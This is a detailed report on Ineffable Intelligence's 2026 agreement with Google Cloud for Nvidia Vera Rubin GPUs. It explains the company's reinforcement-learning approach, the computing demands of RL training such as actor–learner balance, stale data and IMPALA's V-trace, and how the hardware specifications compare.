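# Ineffable Intelligence's choice of Google Cloud and Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs

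## The June 2026 announcement and the company behind it

Ineffable Intelligence is a London artificial-intelligence company founded and run by David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The company wants to build superintelligence, by which Silver means AI that goes beyond human limits in science, mathematics and technology. It plans to do this without human data, using reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The project needs many computers, and on 16 June 2026, at Google Cloud's summit in London, the company announced that it had chosen Google Cloud to supply them.

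In its press release for the day, Google Cloud, the arm of Google that rents out computing, announced a "strategic partnership" under which it will provide the infrastructure for Ineffable's laboratory and Ineffable will deploy "one of the largest clusters of A5X" (Google Cloud, 2026). A5X is a type of machine that Google Cloud rents out. It is built around the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer from the chip company Nvidia that joins 72 Rubin GPUs, which do most of the calculation, with 36 general-purpose Vera CPUs. Nvidia makes the hardware but is not a party to the agreement in the release.

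Ineffable intends to use the machines to develop what it calls a superlearner, a system that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, from elementary motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. The company expects this system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then surpass them, and it compares the result it hopes for to Darwin's. These are ambitions, and in June the company had "no product, no revenue, and no public roadmap", according to The Next Web's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

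### Reinforcement learning, language models and rented chips

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, usually in a game or a simulator, receives a numerical score for how well it did, called the reward, and changes itself to score higher. The people who run the training decide how to compute the reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, likens the process to operant conditioning, the psychologist's term for learning through reward and punishment. In chess, for example, a designer might award one point for a win and nothing for anything else. The program starts by moving more or less at random and, without ever being shown a good move, has to find out over a very large number of games which of its moves led to the point.

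By contrast, large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn from a vast body of existing text, most of it written by people. In this phase, called pretraining, the model learns to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, which includes some reinforcement learning. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes a common form in which people give each of the model's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the model comes to produce more of what they liked.

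Both methods run on clusters of GPUs, or graphics processing units. A GPU carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the same ability suits them to neural networks, the layers of arithmetic inside nearly all current AI systems. One GPU is far too slow for a frontier project, so laboratories use fast networks to link large numbers of them into a cluster that can work on a single job.

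Few young companies build their own data centers. Most rent computing from a cloud provider, which buys the chips, puts up the building, and supplies the power, cooling and network. The customer uses the machines remotely for a fee. This avoids years of construction and a huge initial expense, but makes the customer dependent on the provider's stock, prices and timetable. Providers call one rental unit an instance. A5X instances are "bare metal", meaning the customer gets the physical machine, with no software layer dividing it among tenants. Google Cloud announced them in April 2026 as part of AI Hypercomputer, its combined offer of AI chips, networking, storage and software.

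### How the company came about

In November 2025, George "Geordie" Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor, set up the company that Silver now runs, according to records Kahn found at Companies House, the British company register. Silver was then still employed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though he had been on sabbatical for some months and never formally went back. He became a director of Ineffable on 16 January 2026. Kahn reported the new venture two weeks later, when it was recruiting researchers and looking for investors.

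About a month after Silver's appointment, Rose ceased to be a "person with significant control", the register's term for someone who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes or controls it in some other way. He stepped down as a director in July. He describes himself as a "founding advisor". A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose is a friend who helped Silver get the company up and running, and that Silver does not regard him as a cofounder.

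Ineffable Intelligence launched publicly in April 2026 with a $1.1 billion seed round, its first large sale of shares to investors. It announced an engineering collaboration with Nvidia in May and its agreement with Google Cloud in June.

In September the press reported that the company had added six cofounders. Four of them had worked with Silver at Google DeepMind: Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Lasse Espeholt and Junhyuk Oh. Alexandre Laterre had been head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company that the biotechnology firm BioNTech bought in 2023. Heather Gorham came from Flying Fish, a Seattle venture capital firm and one of Ineffable's first investors. Ineffable confirmed the six to Kahn but would say nothing more. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, pointed out that the title of cofounder is honorary, since the company was ten months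 old by then. At least one of the six had arrived well before September, because Nvidia had called Espeholt a cofounder in July.

An outsider can learn more about the company's plans from these appointments than from most of its published statements. Apps, Czarnecki and Oh all worked on AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best human players. Oh led reinforcement learning on that project and will do the same at Ineffable. Constantin sees the appointments as rebuilding one particular team from the years before DeepMind turned to its Gemini models. This fits those three well but the other three less well, since Espeholt is known to Constantin's readers for weather-prediction models, Laterre comes from another company and Gorham comes from finance.

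Silver was among DeepMind's first employees after its founding in 2010, led its reinforcement-learning group for more than a decade, and is a professor at University College London. After AlphaGo, he led AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. He also worked on AlphaProof, a system for competition mathematics, and was one of many contributors who co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Gemini.

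### Why the press calls it "anti-LLM"

That last item seems inconsistent with the description of his company as an "anti-LLM" developer. The description comes from Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, and Google Cloud's release does not use it. There are still good grounds for it. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, in which partners Huang and Lin of the venture capital firm Sequoia announced its investment, summed up the method with the words "No pre-training". NVIDIA wrote in July that Ineffable was developing its systems through reinforcement learning "instead of using large language models".

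Silver's reasons predate the company. On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, he called language models powerful but limited by human knowledge, and argued that an AI has to work things out for itself to go beyond what people know. Computer Weekly reports that the company calls this obstacle the "human data ceiling". Kahn adds an argument about post-training. If human judges assign the reward, they may mark down a brilliant action that looks to them like a blunder, and the model will then learn to avoid it.

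The second strand is weaker, because the makers of language models do not rely on human judges alone. *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (Barrett and Bartoletti, 2026), a monthly review of Google Cloud's products, describes what it calls a standard loop for training AI agents, in which a language model writes code, a separate computer runs it, and the outcome determines the reward. A language model can therefore earn reward for a solution that every expert would have thought wrong, provided that it works.

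Ineffable's disagreement with the rest of the industry is narrower than "anti-LLM" suggests. Both use reinforcement learning, but they disagree about what should come before it. The large laboratories apply it to a model already trained on much of what people have written, whereas Ineffable proposes to start without any human text.

### "Preferred" or "exclusive"

Reports differ on how firmly the June agreement commits Ineffable to Google. The release uses the phrase "preferred cloud partner", while Computer Weekly uses "exclusive infrastructure partner" and The Next Web uses "the infrastructure partner".

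A customer turns to a preferred supplier first, but can still rent from someone else or buy its own machines if that supplier runs short or charges too much. An exclusive supplier is the only one the customer may use. If the agreement were exclusive, a delay at Google would hold up all of Ineffable, and Ineffable could not quote a competitor's price when negotiating a renewal. Ineffable would also depend entirely on the parent of a rival, because Google owns DeepMind, which Silver left and which is pursuing much the same goal.

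The release is a better authority than Computer Weekly's article on whether the deal is exclusive. Google Cloud issued the release, which includes a statement from Ineffable's chief executive, Silver. Google Cloud also had a strong commercial reason to write "exclusive" if the contract allowed it. Computer Weekly's article prints the same statement from Silver, follows the release closely in its account of the deal, and gives no separate source for "exclusive", which is most probably a journalist's paraphrase.

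The word "preferred" has no fixed legal meaning. It could mean a promise to spend a minimum sum with Google, a right for Google to match other offers, or very little. Only the contract would show which, and neither company has published it.

Google Cloud's phrase "one of the largest clusters of A5X" compares the cluster only with others built on A5X, a single Google Cloud product. Computer Weekly turned this into one of the world's largest clusters of Vera Rubin GPUs, which is a much bigger claim, since CoreWeave, Microsoft, Oracle and others also run Vera Rubin machines. Even the narrower claim is hard to test. The hardware was still "forthcoming" in June, as The Next Web noted, so Google Cloud was ranking a cluster that did not yet exist when there were few or no other A5X clusters. The machine type doesn't narrow down the cluster's size either, since A5X clusters can grow to tens of thousands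 of GPUs at one site and nearly a million across several, according to NVIDIA. A customer with a few thousand GPUs might rank among the largest in the first months and look small a year later.

### What the release leaves out

The release omits five terms needed to judge the size of the deal, though its wording can lead a hasty reader to think some of them are there.

| Missing term | Nearest thing to it in the release |
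|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | "One of the largest clusters of A5X" |
| Price | The size of Ineffable's seed round, which is the company's money from investors and not the value of the contract |
| Length of the contract | Nothing |
| Site of the machines | A reference to Ineffable's operations in London, which concerns its staff |
| Start date | The future tense: Ineffable "will" use the machines |

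Without the number of GPUs and the length of the contract, outsiders cannot estimate the price, and so cannot work out how much of the seed round the cluster will consume. The release also leaves the start date unclear. In it, Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said that Ineffable "is leveraging" the AI Hypercomputer, as if work had begun. He may have meant that Ineffable was already renting other Google machines, or he may have used the present tense loosely, as executives do in press releases.

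### Disclosures from July to December 2026

Five weeks later, on 21 July, Nvidia announced that Google Cloud's first A5X instance was "now up and running" for Ineffable. Espeholt said the two suppliers had given the company early access to Vera Rubin and that its engineers were already testing infrastructure for their superlearners. The first machine was therefore working by 21 July. The announcement does not establish when the cluster was running, because an instance is a unit of rental and Nvidia did not say how many GPUs this one had. Testing infrastructure is also an earlier stage than training a superlearner. The trade press, including Mitchell (2026) in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported the news the next day but relied on Nvidia's word and added no detail.

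In October Google Cloud and Nvidia announced that A5X would go on general sale in November. In the Ukrainian trade press, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026) reported that Ineffable had been the first company to get access to the machines. It also quoted a new statement from Silver, who said their speed matters because a superlearner needs a very fast link between the part of the system that generates experience and the part that learns from it. The same announcement gave a figure of 960,000 Rubin GPUs, which is the total Google Cloud plans to expand to across many sites and for all its customers. Ineffable's share is unknown.

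The October reports give a little evidence about where Ineffable's machines are, but they disagree. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews reports in *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) that A5X will go on general sale in Europe in November. According to the Ukrainian report, A5X will launch in November and reach Europe later. If the Ukrainian report is right, the machine Ineffable was using in July may well have been outside Europe, despite the talk in June of a new European frontier in AI. But early access for one favoured customer need not follow the general release schedule, and neither outlet gives a location for Ineffable's machines.

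In Google Cloud's own review of October, Barrett and Bartoletti mention updates to A5X and include customer news about several AI companies, but not Ineffable. As of early December 2026, neither party has made public the number of GPUs, the price, the contract length or the site. The July instance is still the only part of the cluster that either supplier has reported to be running.

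## What reinforcement learning demands of a computer cluster

In the June release, Google Cloud gave a technical reason for the partnership, saying that learning from experience places "fundamentally different demands" on computing infrastructure than training on static datasets does. NVIDIA makes much the same claim about the training pipeline it is developing with Ineffable. Both companies have a commercial interest in the claim, but outsiders can check it against DeepMind's published descriptions of how it built its large RL systems and later accounts by engineers elsewhere of their trouble running RL on language models. The claim holds up well for RL in general, but it is weaker as an explanation of how Ineffable differs from other laboratories, since most of the unusual demands already arise when a laboratory trains an LLM with RL.

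In pretraining, the text exists before the run begins, so engineers can divide it into equal pieces and feed every chip at a constant rate for weeks. An RL system has to generate its own data while it trains, and the data depend on what it has learned so far. The cluster must therefore run the model, run the environment it acts in, and train the model, all at matching speeds.

### One cycle of training

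Engineers usually divide the machines into actors, which produce experience, and learners, which train on it. Each actor holds a copy of the policy, the learned rule that picks the next action. In practice, the policy is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The cycle starts when an actor feeds the current situation into the network and gets back an action, such as a chess move or, for a language model, the next token (a word or part of a word).

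When a large network acts, it strains a chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, more than the chip's capacity for arithmetic. To produce one token, a GPU normally has to read the whole network. A network of 50 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 100 gigabytes, and reading it at 10 terabytes a second takes a hundredth of a second. At one token per reading, a single answer can't grow faster than 100 tokens a second, however fast the GPU does arithmetic. Engineers reduce the problem by generating many answers at once, so that each reading can be used for all of them. The problem hardly arises in pretraining, because the whole text already exists and the GPU can process thousands of tokens at a time.

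The actor then sends the action to the environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a computer, and observes what has changed. CPUs do most of this work. While they run a program that a language model has written, for example, the GPU holding the model may sit idle. Google reports the same problem with its own AI chips, called TPUs, when a model executes code, queries a database or waits for a web search.

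Scoring the result can take very little computation or a great deal. In chess, it only requires applying the rules to see who has won. A program is scored on whether it passes tests, which again run on CPUs. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, list reward calculation among the jobs for which Google offers CPU machines. If another neural network scores the result, that takes GPU time as well.

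The actor sends the finished record, called a rollout, to the learners, which calculate how to change each parameter so that the policy earns more reward. This step makes heavy use of the GPUs' arithmetic and of the network, since learners that share a job must combine their results after every batch. It closely resembles pretraining, and the same hardware suits both.

Finally, the learners send the new policy back to the actors, a step that pretraining lacks. The 100-gigabyte network in the example would take two seconds to cross a 400-gigabit-per-second link, and a large cluster has to deliver it repeatedly to many groups of actors. In *Minimize idle accelerators*, Lamba and Kamal (2026) count this transfer as one of the times when actors are idle, and mention a separate tool that Google is building to make it faster and more reliable.

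*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds support to the two suppliers' case for "fundamentally different demands". It reports that rollout and training, the two halves of the cycle, have fundamentally different resource requirements, and that rollout usually takes up most of the running time. Two of the researchers work at Google, but the others are at universities.

### The objective and the update

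The mathematics explains why an RL system cannot simply stockpile data and train on it later. Write π(a|x) for the probability that the policy π picks action a in situation x. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E means the average over everything that might happen when π picks the actions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

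A policy-gradient method climbs towards a higher J in small steps. After each action aₜ in situation xₜ, the learner changes the parameters, written together as θ, by the rule

θ ← θ + α · (Gₜ − V(xₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ|xₜ)

The last factor, ∇ log π(aₜ|xₜ), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable in that situation. Gₜ is the discounted reward the system collected from step t onwards, and V(xₜ) is its learned estimate of what it normally collects from there. The number α sets the step size.

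Suppose a chess program gets one point for a win and none for a loss, and V(xₜ) is 0.4. If the discount is too small to matter, the bracket is +0.6 after a win, which makes the move more likely, and −0.4 after a loss, which makes it less likely. One game is poor evidence about one move, so the learner averages over thousands of games.

The average E is taken over actions chosen by the current policy. As soon as the learner changes θ, the stored rollouts come from an older policy, and applying the rule to them no longer reliably increases expected reward. Pretraining text remains usable when the parameters change. An RL cluster therefore has to keep producing fresh experience and get it to the learners quickly.

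### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In synchronous training, the actors finish a batch of rollouts and stop while the learners update the policy. The actors then start again with the new version. Every rollout comes from the current policy, but part of the cluster is always idle, waiting for the rest to finish.

Chips stand idle for longer when rollouts vary in length. If most of a thousand rollouts take one minute and the slowest takes ten, most actors work for one minute and stand idle for nine, while the learners stand idle for all ten. Lamba and Kamal put total idle time at 40% to 60% of the time the chips are reserved for the job.

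In asynchronous training, actors keep producing rollouts with whatever copy of the policy they have while learners keep updating the policy. This makes the rollouts stale. If a rollout takes ten minutes and the learners update the policy every minute, the rollout ends about ten versions behind.

Many systems therefore limit how many versions behind a rollout may be, which engineers call bounded staleness. The limit brings back some of the waiting. Lamba and Kamal explain that generation remains the bottleneck, so the learners still run out of sufficiently fresh rollouts, and a tighter limit lengthens the gaps. Zhang (2026) calls the idle time structural, because a few very long rollouts, pauses for outside tools and the unequal needs of actors and learners leave gaps that no rearrangement within a single training job can remove.

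### How IMPALA corrects for stale data

Another approach is to accept stale rollouts and correct for their age. Lasse Espeholt worked on this at DeepMind. He is now in charge of Ineffable's "compute, infrastructure, and engineering strategy", Kahn reported, citing his LinkedIn profile. In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), actors copy the latest policy at the start of each rollout, run it for a fixed number of steps and put the result in a queue for the learner. They also send the probabilities that their copy gave to its actions, because the correction, V-trace, depends on them.

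Suppose the actor's old copy of the policy, μ, chose an action with probability 0.5, while the learner's current policy, π, would choose it with probability 0.1. The action appears five times as often in the data as it would under π, so the learner should give each instance a weight of π/μ = 0.2. If the two probabilities were swapped, the weight would be 5. A few very large weights can make training erratic, so V-trace caps them.

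The learner works backwards from the end of the rollout and computes a corrected target vₜ for its estimate V(xₜ):

vₜ = V(xₜ) + ρₜ · [rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)] + γcₜ · [vₜ₊₁ − V(xₜ₊₁)]

Both ρₜ and cₜ are the ratio π(aₜ|xₜ)/μ(aₜ|xₜ), each with its own cap. The first square bracket measures how much better or worse the step was than V had predicted. The second carries back corrections from later steps. The policy update is the rule given earlier, multiplied by ρₜ and with rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ in place of Gₜ. If the actor's copy is up to date, the ratio is 1 everywhere and, with caps of at least 1, V-trace becomes the ordinary calculation for fresh data.

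The cap on ρ biases the estimates, so they converge to the value of a policy between μ and π rather than the value of π itself. The cap on c affects only how fast they converge. Espeholt and colleagues tried caps on ρ of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1 worked best.

They then trained a small network on five tasks in a simulated 3D world, with and without the correction. In a second round they drew half of each batch from a store of older rollouts, to make the data staler. The scores are comparable only within a row.

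| Task | V-trace | No correction | V-trace, staler data | No correction, staler data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 46.8 | 40.3 | 47.1 | 35.0 |
| Keys-and-doors puzzle | 32.9 | 29.1 | 35.8 | 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 | 5.0 | 34.5 | 2.8 |
| Searching for goals | 229.2 | 94.9 | 250.8 | 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 | 16.1 | 46.9 | 11.2 |

The staler data lowered the score on every task without correction, but raised it on every task with V-trace. The case for V-trace in particular is less clear than the case for correction in general, because a simpler method, which weights each step separately and does not carry the correction along the rollout, beat V-trace on the water maze in both rounds and on the puzzle in the first.

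V-trace is also limited on long tasks. It multiplies the weights cₜ along the rollout, and with caps of 1 their product can only shrink. If each were 0.9, an event would have a weight of about 0.005 in the update for a state 50 steps earlier. This protects the learner from misleading old data, but it also learns very little from that data, so the actors' work is mostly wasted.

IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second, or 21 billion a day, using 500 CPUs for acting and one GPU for learning. On a set of 30 tasks, it took about 10 hours to reach the level that A3C, an earlier and widely used system, approached after seven and a half days. Training a larger network was seven times as fast with eight learner GPUs as with one.

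More recent gains are smaller, partly because the systems they improve on are better. In tests published in 2026, software that reorganises rollouts and training for language models and robot control ran 1.07 to 2.43 times as fast as existing RL systems, and a design for language models that use tools cut training time by a factor of 1.31 to 2.05. The gain evidently depends a great deal on the task, ranging from hardly worth the trouble to enough to halve the computing bill.

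### Dividing the chips between acting and learning

A laboratory that has chosen its method still has to decide how many chips should act and how many should learn. Suppose each actor chip makes a samples a second, each learner chip can process b samples a second, and the learners use every sample r times. With A actor chips and L learner chips, neither side waits if

r · a · A = b · L

The actors' share of the chips, A/(A + L), is then b/(ra + b). If a = 100, b = 1,000 and r = 2, the share is 1,000/1,200, or 83%. In a cluster of 1,200 chips, 1,000 actors would make 100,000 samples a second, and 200 learners would process each sample twice.

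Underestimating the actors' speed wastes more chips than overestimating it. If the actors are half as fast as planned, the 200 learners are idle half the time, which wastes the equivalent of 100 chips. The waste rises to the equivalent of 500 chips if the actors are twice as fast as planned, because the learners can use only half of their output. The laboratory could use the surplus by turning some actors into learners, if its chips and software allow it.

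Using each sample more often also reduces the number of actors needed. The balanced share falls from 91% at r = 1 to 71% at r = 4. But a sample is older each time the learner reuses it, so the reduction depends on how well the method handles stale data.

The calculation leaves out the CPUs, the network and the unevenness of rollouts, but the ratio it describes, of generation speed to training speed, matters in practice. The engineers of llm-d, an open-source project for running language models on clusters, call it the largest single influence on the cost of RL infrastructure. Garg and Li (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, models generation, training and staleness together to decide how to divide its GPUs before it starts an expensive run.

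Silver's AlphaZero is an extreme case. It learned by self-play, with actors generating games by playing the current policy against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network, so almost 99% of the chips generated games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), they gave the number of training chips as 16, which would make that share even higher.

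The preprint's figures for chess explain the imbalance. The learners processed 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions in nine hours, or about 1,400 positions a second for each of the 64 chips. An actor took 40 milliseconds to choose a move because it first ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue. If each actor chip played one move at a time, it produced only 25 positions a second. That assumption fits the reported total of 44 million games, since it implies about 92 moves a game, counting both sides.

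AlphaZero's proportions are a poor guide to Ineffable's, however. Its actor and learner chips belonged to different generations, and a computer can apply the rules of chess almost instantly, so the environment needs very little computing power. Still, thinking before each action takes a lot of computation, so a system that searches or reasons at length while it acts will need most of its chips for acting, as AlphaZero did.

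### Idle chips and overloaded sandboxes

Google's engineers have recently tried to reduce idle time by alternating independent RL training jobs on the same chips. In July 2026 Lamba and Kamal reported that this had raised the duty cycle, the share of time a chip spends doing useful work, from about 40% to 70%. When one job pauses, the software copies the contents of GPU memory to CPU memory, loads another job's saved state and runs that job until it pauses. If the swaps take little time, the same chips do 1.75 times as much work.

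The figure comes from Google's own initial benchmarks, though the method has a sound basis. Zhang found that the idle gaps of different RL jobs tend to fall at different times, so one job can often run in another's gaps. Interleaving jobs this way raises the cluster's total output but does not make any single job finish sooner. It also requires a second job, which a laboratory running dozens of experiments will have but one using its whole cluster to train a single superlearner will not.

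In September, Barrett and Bartoletti named three bottlenecks in training a language model with tens of thousands of simultaneous rollouts. One is idle accelerators. The other two concern sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the model's programs run. The second bottleneck is "image cardinality", the number of different software packages from which the sandboxes have to start, since a thousand programming tasks may each need their own. The third is a saturated control plane, which means that the software that starts, tracks and stops the sandboxes cannot keep up.

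Google's tutorial for engineers, *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, attributes the overload to common evaluation software that starts a new container (a sealed package holding a program and everything it needs) for every task. When hundreds of rollouts run in parallel, the constant starting and stopping puts a severe load on Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers, and the delays make rapid RL training impossible.

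Google's remedy is to keep a pool of sandboxes ready and reuse them between rollouts. Cross (2026), in *GKE Agent Sandbox Cuts RL Cold-Starts to Seconds*, reports that start-up times fell from 45–85 seconds to 1–9 seconds and the longest waits from seven and a half minutes to under ten seconds. These are again Google's own measurements. If they are typical, GPUs lost a good part of their time in RL waiting for sandboxes, a delay that faster chips would not have removed.

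### What a system without human data would add

Laboratories that train LLMs with RL already deal with large-scale generation during training, sending new weights back to the actors, stale data and overloaded sandboxes. The first difference is that Ineffable's cluster would do a larger share of this irregular work. A laboratory that builds LLMs can keep its chips busy with a long, regular pretraining run before the irregular work begins. Ineffable proposes to skip that run, so nearly all of its cluster's work would be irregular.

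It would also start with an untrained policy. RL on a language model starts with a system that already solves some of its problems, and a task it solves one time in ten yields one success per ten rollouts on average. If random behaviour succeeds one time in a million, the actors need a million rollouts per success on average, and the learners have little to learn from until the first one. Designers can make this easier by starting with simpler tasks or adding smaller rewards along the way. Self-play avoids much of the difficulty, because a policy facing an equally strong opponent wins about as often as it loses, but it needs a task structured like a game.

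The environment would need much more computing. Huang and Lin, the investors at Sequoia, write of an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", and that world has to be computed for as long as the training lasts. In 2018, when Espeholt and colleagues ran IMPALA on a single machine with a GPU, drawing even simple 3D scenes limited its speed. They also compared IMPALA with a design in which all the environments waited for one another after each step. That design handled 13,000 frames a second on a simple task but only 5,500 on one with slow restarts and episodes of varying length, while IMPALA handled 21,000 and 24,000. A richer world would need far more computing, the time it took would probably vary more, and it might compete with the policy for the same GPUs.

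Experience from such a world also contains more data than text. Ten thousand tokens of text fit into tens of kilobytes, so in language-model RL the main load on the network between actors and learners comes from sending the policy to the actors. Images or detailed physical states would add a large flow of data from the actors back to the learners. The size of that flow can't be estimated, because Ineffable has not said what its system will perceive, and NVIDIA says such experience may require entirely new kinds of model.

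Long tasks would make staleness much worse. IMPALA introduced V-trace for actors that lag behind the learner by several updates. If a superlearner spent three days on one scientific problem while the learners updated the policy every five minutes, the rollout would finish 864 versions behind. A faster network would not help, because the delay comes from the length of the task, but Ineffable could update less often, learn from unfinished rollouts or find a better correction.

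The right division of chips between acting and learning would also change during training. An agent's early attempts are short and need little compute. If later tasks halved the rate at which each actor chip produces samples, the balanced share of actors in the earlier example would rise from 83% to 91%. A single run meant to lead from basic movement to scientific discovery would probably involve much larger changes. This is a reason to prefer chips that can switch between the two roles. Google designed its newest TPUs as a pair, which Vahdat and Lohmeyer describe as one chip for training and another for RL and running finished models. The same Nvidia GPU can take either role.

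## Choosing the chips, the network and the cloud provider

Ineffable chose to use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs on Google Cloud. Google Cloud also offers TPUs that Google designed partly for RL, and several other companies rent out the same Nvidia racks. Ineffable has published reasons only for its choice of cloud provider.

### The Rubin GPU and the Vera CPU

A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second, according to the specifications NVIDIA listed in November 2026. The 50-billion-parameter network in the earlier example takes up 100 gigabytes, so it fits on one GPU, which can read it 192 times a second. If each read produces one action, a single rollout can add at most 192 actions a second. On a GPU from the previous generation, GB300, the limit would be 80.

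The chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. For training, Nvidia quotes 35 petaflops (million billion operations a second) with 4-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit numbers and 4 with 16-bit numbers. A new kind of model may need 16-bit precision at first. If Ineffable's models do, the chip will run at about a ninth of its 4-bit speed.

Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for inference (running a trained model), but labels this figure "sparse", meaning that the chip skips part of the arithmetic. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, write that Rubin does this in a new way, by keeping two of every four intermediate values and setting the others to zero. Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy.

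Every two GPUs share one Vera CPU, which has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of its own memory. That may not be much CPU capacity for RL. IMPALA used 500 CPUs to feed a single learner GPU, though those CPUs ran the policy as well as the environments. If Ineffable's simulators run on CPUs, the company may have to rent more CPUs in separate machines. Google Cloud offers machines with its own Axion processors and others with Intel or AMD chips.

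A faster CPU would reduce the need. NVIDIA reported in July that DeepInfra, which runs AI models for customers, had tested Vera on its own systems and found it up to 2.2 times as fast as other CPUs at coordinating AI agents. Those agents use language models and software tools, so the result may not hold for a physics simulator.

### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

A network called NVLink connects every GPU in the NVL72 rack to every other. Each GPU can exchange 3 terabytes a second with the rest of the rack, but only 0.45 terabytes a second with anything outside it. If half of that bandwidth is available in each direction, sending the 100-gigabyte policy from one GPU to another takes about 0.07 seconds within a rack and 0.44 seconds between racks. An RL system can therefore save time by sending one copy of a new policy to each rack and having the GPUs there copy it to one another.

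Ineffable chose these machines when Nvidia was promising more. At the launch in January 2026 the company gave the GPU's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. In the autumn it lowered the figure in what Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, called a quiet edit of the specification sheet. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the figures before and after:

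| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Bandwidth out of the rack | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |

The figures for arithmetic and GPU memory capacity did not change. SemiAnalysis had expected the shortfall in memory bandwidth. To catch up with a competing chip from AMD, Nvidia had asked its suppliers for memory much faster than the industry standard, and they were struggling to make it.

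The cuts matter more to Ineffable than to most customers. They reduced memory bandwidth by 13% and interconnect by 17%, and NVIDIA had said in May that RL strains both in ways pretraining doesn't. In the example above, the limit on a single rollout drops from 220 actions a second to 192.

Rubin is still a large advance. Google Cloud's A4X Max machines use GB300, so their documentation can be compared with Nvidia's current figures.

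| Per GPU | GB300 in A4X Max | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 279 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, not sparse | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 2.3 |
| Bandwidth out of the rack, each way | 900 Gb/s | 1,800 Gb/s | 2.0 |
| CPU memory | 240 GB | up to 750 GB | up to 3.1 |

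Older comparisons are more favorable. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) carefully separated Nvidia's specifications from its marketing claims and calculated in January that memory bandwidth had grown by a factor of 2.74, which was correct based on the figures at the time.

The last row of the table is the least certain. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* describes a revised rack with about 28 terabytes of CPU memory instead of about 54, because memory would otherwise have made up an estimated 29% of the rack's component cost. Nvidia's page lists "up to 54 TB", which is compatible with either version. The smaller version would have about 9 gigabytes per CPU core instead of 17, leaving less room for simulators that keep a detailed world in memory.

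### Virgo between the racks and Jupiter beyond them

An A5X rack connects to two networks, Jupiter and Virgo. Kurian praised "Jupiter networking" in Google's June release about the deal, while Google and Nvidia describe A5X as using Virgo.

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) explains how Google divides traffic between two networks. Virgo carries traffic between accelerators (GPUs or TPUs) in different racks. Jupiter connects the accelerators to storage and general-purpose computers, and links separate sites for very large training runs.

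In an RL cluster, Virgo would carry the updates that learners exchange and the new policies sent to the actors. If the environments run on separate CPU machines, every observation and action would cross Jupiter. Jupiter could then be busier in Ineffable's cluster than in one that pretrains a language model, so Kurian's choice of network may have been more apt than it looks. Ineffable has not said where its environments will run.

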